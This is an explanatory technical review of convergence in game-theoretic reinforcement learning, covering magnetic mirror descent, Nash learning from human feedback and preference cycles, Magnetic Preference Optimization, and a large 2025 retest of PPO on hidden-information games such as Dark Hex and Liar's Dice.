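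A good policy may still appear earlier in the run. Besides the latest and best policies, Cai and colleagues consider a random iterate, which is a policy pair picked at random from the run and then kept fixed. Its expected gap is the average of the gaps over the run, not the gap of the average policy. The table gives bounds that hold for all games of a given size that have an equilibrium using every action.

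| Policy kept from a run of $T$ updates | Optimistic gradient steps | Optimistic multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Gap shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$ | No shared bound that goes to zero |
| Random | At least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$ | No shared bound better than $1/\log T$ |
| Best | At least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$ | At least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, with two actions per player |

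A rate of $1/\log T$ is very slow, since halving the gap requires squaring the number of updates. The random iterate does badly because the poor policies come in long blocks. In the example above, the gap stays large for roughly $1/\delta$ consecutive updates, which is enough to keep the average gap over the run high.

The latest policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges at an exponential rate if the constants can depend on the game, but the number of updates in the guarantee grows at least exponentially in $1/\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, that number is on the order of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Cai and colleagues proved that a random iterate has an expected gap proportional to $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$, which is a much milder dependence on the game.

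Comparing two algorithms with the same squared-distance penalty helps separate the effect of memory from that of the penalty. Optimistic gradient steps use this penalty, start each update from a recent policy, and have a shared $T^{-1/2}$ bound. Optimistic follow the regularized leader can use the same penalty but works from the total of all past payoffs. Cai and colleagues proved that with this penalty, even its random iterate has no shared bound that goes to zero. MMD discounts old payoffs, so its theorem gives a rate that depends on $\eta$ and $\alpha$ but not on how rare an action is at equilibrium. However, that guarantee applies to the regularized game, and reducing the bias from regularization still takes extra updates.

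### MMD in experiments

Sokota and colleagues compared MMD with CFR and CFR+ in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a 2×2 version of Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves) and Liar's Dice with four-sided dice. They ran one version of MMD with a falling temperature and another with a moving magnet. CFR+ did best overall, but both versions of MMD matched or beat ordinary CFR without averaging policies. In Leduc, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations. The best result in Perolat and colleagues' 2021 paper was about the same but took 200,000 iterations. All of these runs used tables and exact action values, so they tested the update rules rather than whether a network could learn from sampled hands.

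With neural networks, neither MMD nor R-NaD is consistently better. Holeček and Lisý trained both on Goofspiel with 13 cards and on Battleship with a 5×5 grid. They froze each policy, trained ten PPO opponents against it from each seat, and kept the best result for each seat. The sum of the two results estimates NashConv, the undivided duality gap. Since the PPO opponents may miss the best response, the true gap can be larger. The table gives averages over ten training runs, plus or minus two standard deviations.

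| Training batches | Goofspiel, MMD | Goofspiel, R-NaD | Battleship, MMD | Battleship, R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.827 ± 0.076 | 0.742 ± 0.388 | 1.306 ± 0.070 | 1.416 ± 0.066 |
| 20,000 | 0.741 ± 0.093 | 0.448 ± 0.247 | 1.161 ± 0.095 | 1.326 ± 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.022 ± 0.150 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |

R-NaD finished well ahead in Goofspiel, while MMD had a small lead in Battleship. MMD hardly improved in Goofspiel over the last 10,000 batches, as expected if it were close to a biased limit. But Holeček and Lisý used one fixed, uniform magnet and the same settings in every game, so we can't tell from the results whether the cause was bias or settings that suited Goofspiel badly.

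Sokota and colleagues had already compared MMD with PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's moves. They implemented MMD by changing the KL penalty in an existing PPO program. They trained each policy for 10 million steps, then trained a deep Q-network for another 10 million steps to exploit it. The network won much less against MMD than against PPO or NFSP, and MMD also won the direct matches. More training reliably made MMD and NFSP harder to exploit, but not PPO.

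Sokota and colleagues tuned the temperature and step size for MMD but left the other two methods at their default settings. A uniform magnet is the same as an entropy bonus, which PPO can also use. The experiment therefore couldn't separate the effect of MMD's new update rule from the effect of tuning, so it was weaker evidence than it first appeared that ordinary policy gradient methods need a game-theoretic correction.

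## 2023–2024: Language-model preference training as a game, and the Kuhn poker comparison

Developers usually train a language model on human preferences as a last step. People read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response. The poker results matter only if the training involves an opponent, and the most common version of preference training doesn't involve one.

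### Training on a fixed reward model

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. It usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

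A response that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons.

The developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model, typically with PPO, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. This is ordinary maximisation. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, whatever the model did earlier in the run. In Kuhn poker, the value of bluffing with the Jack changed whenever the opponent's calling rate changed. A frozen reward model gives a response the same score throughout, so there is no moving target to circle. PPO can still do badly because of noise or because the scores are wrong, but the theorems on cycling don't apply.

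### Training on a preference model

The alternative is a preference model, which reads both responses and estimates the probability $P(y\succ y')$ directly. It doesn't have to give any response a score of its own. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training the language model to find the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

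where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\pi'$ to the same prompt. This is a preference game. Each player submits a response without seeing the other's, and the preferred response wins. The two win probabilities always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, since neither player has an advantage. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy.

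Often one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons, and the equilibrium policy then always gives that response. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula always have such a winner, which is the response with the highest score. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in this case the equilibrium is the same as the policy that maximises reward.

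The two goals can still differ if the model can't choose the best response to every prompt. Suppose the choice is between a policy that scores 3 on every prompt and one that scores 10 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average score (4 against 3), but under Bradley–Terry the first wins 57% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues give such disagreements as a reason to optimise preferences directly, even where Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly.

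### A population whose majorities form a cycle

The more important difference appears when no response beats all the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population splits into three groups.

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, then B, then C |
| 35% | B, then C, then A |
| 25% | C, then A, then B |

Everyone ranks responses A, B and C consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. A model that always gives the same response therefore loses to one that always gives the response that beats it.

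To find the equilibrium, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three responses. Against this mixture, the amount by which each response's win rate exceeds one half is

$$\text{A: }0.15\,b-0.10\,c,\qquad \text{B: }0.25\,c-0.15\,a,\qquad \text{C: }0.10\,a-0.25\,b.$$

At equilibrium all three are zero, which gives $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$ and $c=0.3$. No response wins more than half the time against this mixture, so no policy does either.

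A reward model can't represent the cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. B scores highest because its average win rate is highest, at 55%. With a uniform reference policy and $\alpha=0.01$, the reward-maximising model gives B 99.9% of the time. Yet 65% of people prefer A to B, and the equilibrium uses B least.

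Munos and colleagues use a similar example with three groups of nearly equal size. A tiny change in the group sizes makes the reward-maximising model switch entirely from one response to another, while the equilibrium mixture changes only slightly. They argue that the mixture better reflects the population's diversity. That is partly a value judgement, since a mixture means two people who ask the same question can get different answers purely by chance.

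The scores also depend on which responses people compared. If the data come from a model that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, most comparisons involve A, and the best-fitting scores put C first because it beats A. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh responses after the language model has moved to B, the new data favour A. Once the language model has moved to A, they favour C, and then B again. Each round is ordinary maximisation, but of scores fitted to the previous version's responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when a model's outputs shape its later training data and its reference policy, training can oscillate persistently for some parameter choices and is stable for others. The results extend to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

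### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, much as in standard RLHF. With strength $\tau$, the first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

They proved that this regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. To reach it they designed an update called Nash-MD, in which the model plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

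$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t^{\mu})}.$$

Suppose the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the reference is uniform, and $\eta\tau=0.1$. The blend gives A about 76% of the time. The model then starts from the blend and shifts toward the responses that beat it.

Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game also starts from the blend but measures payoffs against the current policy. Using the blend as the opponent instead gave Munos and colleagues a simple last-iterate guarantee. With a falling step size, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. At $\tau=0.1$, bringing the divergence below 0.01 takes up to 80,000 updates. The guaranteed rate is much slower than MMD's exponential rate, but the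 bound doesn't get worse when the reference policy gives some responses tiny probabilities, as a language model always does.

Nash-MD approaches a policy with the same kind of bias as MMD with a fixed magnet. In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, this policy gives A 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24%, while the true equilibrium gives them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The best opponent wins 52.5% of comparisons against the Nash-MD policy. Developers may accept this bias on purpose because, as Munos and colleagues point out, a preference model may be less accurate on responses unlike those from the reference policy, and the reference may be known to be safe.

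For neural networks, Munos and colleagues used a policy gradient version of Nash-MD, with a separate setting, $\beta$, for the reference policy's share of the blend. They trained models to summarise posts, then had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare 14 models in pairs. The Nash-MD model with $\beta=0.125$ beat each of the other 13. It won 59.8% of comparisons with the standard RLHF model, 59.2% with a model trained by plain self-play, and 83.7% with a model trained only to beat the fixed starting model. They warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods learned from different models of human preferences.

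These results also include a rare comparison between average and latest policies for language models. In another version of the method, the model plays against a copy whose weights are a moving average of its past weights. The judge preferred the averaged policy to the latest one 65.9% of the time with the slower of two averages, and 48.0% of the time with the faster one. This is weak evidence either way, because averaging weights only approximates averaging policies and a win rate between two models doesn't measure exploitability. One of the 14 models beat all the others, so there is no sign here that a developer would need to mix several of them, though preferences between individual summaries could still form cycles.

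### Self-play with PPO and SAC

Swamy and colleagues studied the preference game without a reference policy. They call its equilibrium a minimax winner, a term from voting theory. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, needs only one learner, whose policy plays both sides. This works because the game is symmetric, so two learners that started with the same policy and used the same deterministic update rule would receive the same payoffs, make the same updates and stay identical. By the regret argument for zero-sum games, the policy's average over the run approaches equilibrium if the update rule has no regret. When one response is clearly preferred to all the others, they proved that the average approaches equilibrium at a rate of about $1/T$ rather than the usual $1/\sqrt T$.

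Their theoretical algorithm uses multiplicative weights. In the three-response example, where A, B and C each have a positive equilibrium probability, the latest policy spirals away from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, with a step size of 1, the policy circles it once in about 73 updates and ends each lap roughly 31% further away.

For larger problems they replaced multiplicative weights with standard deep reinforcement learning:

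1. The program produces a new trajectory, meaning one complete attempt at the task.
2. It compares the trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones and uses the win rate as the reward.
3. PPO or SAC updates the policy with this reward.
4. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

They justify this by treating PPO as an approximation of natural policy gradient, which for some kinds of policy is the same as running multiplicative weights in every state. They treat SAC as an approximation of a closely related procedure.

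The theoretical version of the algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies in the run, and the practical version returns whichever policy did best on validation data, which may not be the latest. In convergence terms, the first relies on the average iterate and the second looks for a good single iterate. Swamy and colleagues list last-iterate convergence as an open problem and mention optimistic mirror descent as a possible way to get it.

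They tested the method without language models, using PPO for tasks with discrete actions and SAC for simulated robots. In one test, three groups had conflicting preferences over three options. The method came very close to the minimax winner for a range of group sizes, while training on a reward model typically ended with a single option. This result supports the method as a whole but can't show whether PPO's latest policy converges, because the algorithm doesn't depend on that policy.

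A more revealing test uses a simulated four-legged robot that moves on a flat surface, with preferences based on where it finishes. A finishing point loses to points in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, going round the centre, and within a slice the point further out wins. No direction is best, so an equilibrium policy has to spread its finishing points evenly around the centre. During training with SAC, the robot's finishing point moved round the centre in full circles. Averaged over the run, this matches the equilibrium, but at any given time the robot finished mostly in one part of the circle, and an opponent could win by aiming slightly ahead of it. Theorists had proved that exact updates cycle, and this test showed cycling in a neural network trained with SAC too, in a game whose preferences were designed to cycle.

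### The argument from Kuhn poker

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* turned these observations into an argument against training language models this way. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People's combined preferences can form cycles, so a model should aim for the equilibrium of the preference game.
2. Mirror descent brings only the average policy to equilibrium, while the latest policy tends to circle it.
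3. Self-play methods for preferences rely on PPO and SAC, which are based on mirror descent.
4. These methods do badly in practice even in a game as small as Kuhn poker.
5. A developer who keeps one model keeps the latest policy, so that model can't fully match human preferences. Using the average would mean storing and running many models.

The evidence for the fourth step is a single figure of Kuhn poker experiments. It uses the duality gap to measure how far the current policy is from equilibrium. The accompanying text names PPO and SAC as examples, then attributes poor last-iterate convergence to "classic Deep RL methods".

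Neither the preprint nor the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives the learning rates, network sizes, entropy coefficients or number of runs for this experiment. The strength of the entropy bonus alone can determine whether players in the $xy$ game spiral outward or inward, and Christodoulou's entropy target for SAC in Atari is far too high for Kuhn poker. A large duality gap could therefore reflect a basic limit of these algorithms or just a poor choice of one setting.

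The theoretical step also applies only loosely to language-model training. Theorists have proved that exact mirror descent cycles when nothing pulls the players toward a fixed policy. PPO only approximates mirror descent, and language-model training nearly always includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which can stop the cycling. The paper's main objection to regularized training is the bias that remains, which is a separate problem from failing to converge.

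The paper also states that the equilibrium policies in a two-player constant-sum game are unique and identical for both players. Kuhn poker is a counterexample, since the first player has a range of equilibrium policies and the two players make different decisions. Munos and colleagues proved that the statement does hold for the regularized preference game.

### How Magnetic Preference Optimization works

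The proposed remedy is to play the preference game with MMD and move the magnet each time both players reach the regularized equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* includes its own proof that the magnets then approach the equilibrium of the original game.

The program for language models is simpler:

1. It makes a frozen copy of the starting model, which serves as both the opponent and the magnet.
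2. For each prompt, the current model writes one response and the frozen copy writes another. The preference model's estimate of the chance that the current model's response wins is the reward.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, which it gets from one additional response, to reduce noise.
4. It takes four gradient steps to raise the expected reward. One KL penalty keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and another keeps it close to where it was before the update.
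5. After a set number of updates, the current model replaces the frozen copy, and a new round begins.

This needs only one extra model in memory. It also changes the algorithm in a way that the convergence theorem doesn't cover. In the theorem, both players keep learning until they reach the regularized equilibrium. In the program, the opponent stands still for the whole round, so each round is ordinary maximisation against a fixed target. With exact updates, a completed round gives

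$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{frozen}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_{\text{frozen}})/\alpha},$$

which is a single multiplicative-weights update with step size $1/\alpha$. Ending the round early only makes the step smaller. From one round to the next, the idealised program is therefore the same method whose latest policy is supposed to be the problem.

The three-response example shows what can happen. The table starts from a uniform policy and uses $\alpha=0.2$, the value in the paper's safety experiments.

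| Round | A | B | C | Win rate against the starting policy | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 38.8% | 25.6% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 40.2% | 18.5% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 36.5% | 13.5% | 51.4% | 54.1% |

The policy does better against the starting policy in every round, but after three rounds it is slightly easier to beat than it was at the start. If the opponent had kept learning as the theorem requires, each round would have brought the policy closer to equilibrium. The example doesn't show how large the effect is for a real language model, where many prompts may have a clear best response and three or four rounds cover only a small part of a cycle.

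### Results on language models

The main experiments in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* concern safety. They start from Gemma-2B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). The prompts come from two safety datasets and are split equally over three rounds. A cost model that played no part in training scores the responses, with lower scores for safer ones. GPT-4o also compares each model with the starting model.

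| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: wins | GPT-4o: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

The version without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together, but did about as well as a single round on one dataset and worse on the other. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the opponent. A model that only has to beat a weak, fixed opponent soon wins nearly every comparison and has little left to learn from.

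Two ablations each changed one part of the method. Keeping the reference policy fixed throughout training gave significantly worse results. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory, since a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. Replacing the KL penalty on each update with clipping, as in PPO, also made the results worse.

The fixed-reference result has a simpler explanation that involves no game. Moving the reference lets the model move further from where it started. If each response had a fixed score and there were no opponent, three completed rounds with a moving reference would give probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{3r(y)/\alpha}$, the same as a single round with a penalty one third as strong. A fair test would compare the moving reference with a fixed one at several lower values of $\alpha$.

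A variant that subtracts the penalty from the reward, as regularized Nash dynamics does, reached a cost of only −4.81 after three rounds, compared with −11.38. The two forms are equivalent in theory, so the gap shows how much implementation can matter, though the variant also differed in penalty strength (0.02 instead of 0.2).

The experiments on general ability used Llama-3-8B and 30,000 prompts over four rounds. The average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines real user questions with existing test questions, the model improved over the rounds and significantly outperformed models trained with PPO or with repeated rounds of DPO.

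### Whether the results support the argument

The training clearly improved the models, but none of the language-model experiments measure a duality gap, so they don't show whether the improvement came from bringing the latest policy closer to equilibrium. Win rates against the starting model can't replace this measurement, because they can rise while the policy becomes easier to beat, as in the three-response example. Estimating the gap would require training another model specifically to beat the final one, as Sokota and colleagues did for board games.

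The safety experiments are also a poor test of cycles. The paper uses safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and the cost model gives each response a single score. If people's judgements of safety follow one scale, the safest response beats all the others and the equilibrium is deterministic. The model then has no mixture to learn, and the average and latest policies don't differ as they do in Kuhn poker.

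The paper's convergence rates also differ between the regularized game and the original one. The paper describes the method as having a linear convergence rate, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each update. That rate comes from the MMD theorem and applies to the regularized game with a fixed magnet. For the original game, the paper's appendix gives a bound on the duality gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of rounds, each containing many updates. The paper gives ordinary mirror descent, which the method is meant to improve on, a rate of $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ updates. The two guarantees have the same form, but the new one applies to the latest policy instead of the average. Cutting the new bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the experiments ran three or four. The proof also uses a squared-distance penalty,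 while the program uses KL divergence.

The PPO comparison doesn't test the argument either. The PPO model trained on a fixed Bradley–Terry reward model and never played the preference game, so it had no equilibrium to circle, and its lower score can't show that its latest policy was doing so. The reward model and the preference model learned from the same data and had similar accuracy on a standard test, which makes it less likely that one method had better feedback. But the PPO settings were mostly the defaults of an existing program, and the experiment changed the objective, the opponent and the update rule at once.

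A direct test would train PPO by self-play on the same preference model, tune its KL penalty and entropy bonus as carefully as those of the new method, and then train new opponents against both final models. Rudolph and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, in hidden-information games much larger than Kuhn poker, and the results favoured PPO.

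## 2025: PPO retested in 7,000 runs on larger games

In papers on hidden-information games, PPO served mostly as a baseline for new methods to beat, and it mostly lost. Rudolph and colleagues suspected its settings were at fault. They tested this with 7,000 training runs on five games far larger than Leduc poker, and presented the results at the ICLR conference in April 2026.

### The policy gradient hypothesis

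Their suspicion came from the success of magnetic mirror descent (MMD). PPO has a counterpart for each of the three parts of MMD's update: the gradient raises expected reward, the entropy bonus stands in for the magnet, and clipping limits how far the policy moves. If MMD does well in these games, there is little reason to expect PPO to do badly.

Rudolph and colleagues turned this into the policy gradient hypothesis. It holds that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, well-tuned policy gradient methods with these three ingredients do at least as well as deep learning methods built on fictitious play, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) or double oracle. Double oracle is a classical approach that repeatedly adds a best response to a growing collection of policies.

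PPO's record could also mean that MMD limits its updates better. MMD penalises the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, while most policy gradient methods use clipping or the divergence in the opposite direction. Rudolph and colleagues accept that the difference matters when the policy is a table and the goal is high precision, but they doubt that it matters much for neural networks.

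They had several reasons to suspect bad tuning. Tuning takes a lot of computation, and researchers with a new method gain little by making the old one look good. Those who believed that PPO couldn't work in these games had no reason to keep searching when it failed. Many papers also compared methods only by playing them against each other, which leaves no clear best setting when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. And the settings that worked for MMD included a much stronger entropy bonus than people normally use with a single learner, so an ordinary search might never have reached them.

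### Five games with millions of information states

To test the hypothesis, Rudolph and colleagues needed games too big for a network to memorise every situation, but small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly. They chose Liar's Dice and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex.

In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making claims about all four dice, such as "two dice showing four", and each claim must be higher than the last. Instead of raising, a player can call the other a liar, and wins if the last claim was false.

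The other four games are two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, played on a 3×3 board where neither player sees the other's moves. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the goal is three in a row. In Dark Hex, the first player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the second tries to connect the left edge to the right. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another one under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

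A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so exploitability can't exceed 1.

| Game | Information states | Game states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.550 |

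The count for Liar's Dice is $15\times2^{20}$, or about 15.7 million, because a player can hold 15 different rolls and there are $2^{20}$ possible bidding histories. The game has 20 possible claims in a fixed order, so each set of claims corresponds to exactly one history.

Unlike the other games, classical Dark Hex has a value of 1, meaning the first player can always win, even without seeing the opponent's stones. Rudolph and colleagues give a deterministic strategy that guarantees the win. A learner has to find a winning plan, but it doesn't have to randomize with precise probabilities, as it would in Kuhn poker.

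The other three board games do require mixing. They involve no chance, so a given pair of deterministic policies always produces the same result, worth 1, 0 or −1. A value such as 0.384 is therefore possible only if at least one player randomizes.

### Computing the exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues compute the best responses in the sequence form, which represents each player's policy by the probabilities of that player's own action sequences. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' policies in this form, the first player's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where $A$ is a fixed payoff matrix. The product $Ay$ gives the payoff of each of the first player's sequences against the second player's policy. To find a best response, they work backward from the last decisions, picking the best action at each information state.

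The table $A$ is too big to store, so the program generates entries on demand. For the board games, it splits the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves and spreads the parts across processor threads. On a 24-core machine, a best-response calculation took 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 for either version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 47 for either version of Dark Hex. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

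The lack of such a tool may partly explain why nobody had challenged the belief about PPO. Samuel Sokota, who worked on both MMD and the new comparison, says in MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field hadn't done the engineering needed for rigorous evaluation, so it was hard to tell which algorithms worked.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

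Three of the seven algorithms were ordinary policy gradient methods, namely PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG). PPG is a relative of PPO that adds a separate training phase for its value estimates. The MMD program was the PPO program with one extra KL penalty, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that penalty fairly well.

The other four came from game theory. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play, and regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) represented methods that add a penalty to the reward. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a deep version of double oracle. It finds an equilibrium mixture of the policies it already has, trains a new network to beat that mixture, adds the network to the collection and repeats.

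ESCHER is a neural-network version of CFR. When CFR uses sampled games, it usually has to divide each result by the probability of the sampled line of play, which produces huge numbers for rare lines and makes the network's training data very noisy. ESCHER avoids the division by learning the value of each history, but it has to explore with uniformly random play, which seldom reaches the positions that matter between good players.

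Rudolph and colleagues trained in two stages. For each algorithm and game, they first tried 50 configurations with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They generated each configuration by multiplying the default values of most tuned settings by random powers of two between 1/8 and 8. They then ran the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability again with ten fresh seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. The fresh seeds matter because the best of 50 configurations ranks first partly by luck, so its original scores would overstate its performance. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the runs used more than 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

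The researchers expected the game-theoretic methods to lose, and they say readers should scrutinise how they tuned those methods. All seven methods used a network with three layers of 512 units, and nearly all the default settings came from public code. The main exception was the entropy coefficient for PPO, MMD and PPG, which defaulted to 0.05, as in the earlier work on MMD, instead of the library's 0.01. The search for these three methods was therefore centred on a value that had already worked for MMD in two of the same games, while NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. This gave the policy gradient methods a modest advantage.

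They also checked whether PSRO's networks needed longer training. Raising the range of training games per best response from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000 made the results worse. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the 10th percentile of exploitability across configurations rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Training each network for longer leaves time for fewer networks in a run of fixed length.

### What the runs found

PPO, MMD and PPG had the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did much worse in every game and PSRO in most, though in classical Dark Hex several PSRO configurations found an exact equilibrium on some seeds. This makes sense because PSRO builds its policies from deterministic ones, and a single deterministic policy is enough to win that game.

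The direct matches gave a similar ranking. The table shows PPO's average result per game, from the version of the paper that Rudolph and colleagues published at ICLR. Each side moved first half the time.

| PPO's opponent | Liar's Dice | Dark Hex | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| PPG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
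| NFSP | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| ESCHER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| PSRO | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In a game without draws, an average of 0.19 means winning 59.5% of the time. R-NaD either came close to the policy gradient methods or lost to them.

In 2022, a tuned MMD beat PPO at its default settings. When both were tuned equally in 2025, they tied, so MMD's extra KL penalty did not explain its earlier advantage.

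Rudolph and colleagues say their results "unambiguously support" the hypothesis, but also that they don't claim to have established it. Four of the five games are close relatives. None is poker, and none has stakes that vary from one game to the next. They tested one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and PSRO in particular has dozens of newer variants. They searched settings within a factor of eight of the defaults and didn't try choices such as a different loss function. In preliminary tests every algorithm kept improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change in longer runs.

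Another limit of the comparison is that NFSP and PSRO, which did worse, use much of a fixed budget to train best responses.

### How much randomness PPO needs

PPO's final exploitability depended heavily on the entropy coefficient. PPO, MMD and PPG did best with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, averaged over games and all other settings. The defaults in common libraries are much lower.

| Library | Default entropy coefficient |
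|---|---|
| Stable Baselines, RLlib | 0 |
| CleanRL | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| OpenSpiel, PufferLib | 0.01 |
| RL-Games, Tianshou | 0 or 0.01 |

The default coefficient in these libraries is therefore between zero and a fifth of the lowest value that worked well on hidden-information games. Because the other settings varied at random, the averages are good evidence that the coefficient itself was responsible. The search included no values below about 0.006, so it doesn't show what happens at zero.

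The PPO program rescales the advantages in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1 before it adds the bonus, so a coefficient of 0.05 acts like a temperature of 0.05 times their original standard deviation, not 0.05 chips or points. A program without this rescaling may need a different coefficient.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, give exact figures for three of the five games. They trained PPO as a baseline for a new method, with a penalty for moving away from uniform play set at four different strengths. This penalty has much the same effect as an entropy bonus, and it fell to half its starting strength by the end of training.

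| Starting strength | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 |

PPO's exploitability was lowest at a penalty strength of 0.05 in all three games and rose on both sides. Too strong a penalty keeps the policy near uniform play, far from equilibrium. It is less clear why too weak a penalty also raises exploitability. The cause may be the circling in the $xy$ game, where a player taking steps of size $\eta$ spirals inward only if the pull is stronger than about $\eta/2$.

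If circling is the problem, smaller steps should also help. When Fan and Farina lowered PPO's clipping range from the usual 0.2 to 0.02 in Abrupt Dark Hex, exploitability fell from 0.209 to 0.123. But smaller steps also reduce the effect of sampling noise, and a stronger bonus also makes the program explore more, so we can't tell from either experiment whether reduced circling explains the improvement.

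A study of a very different card game found a similar optimum. In Big 2, four players race to get rid of 13 cards each by playing singles, pairs and poker-like combinations. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained PPO by self-play with three entropy coefficients. Each final policy then played 1,000 games against each of three simple programs, with copies of that program in all three other seats. An average player would win 25% of the time.

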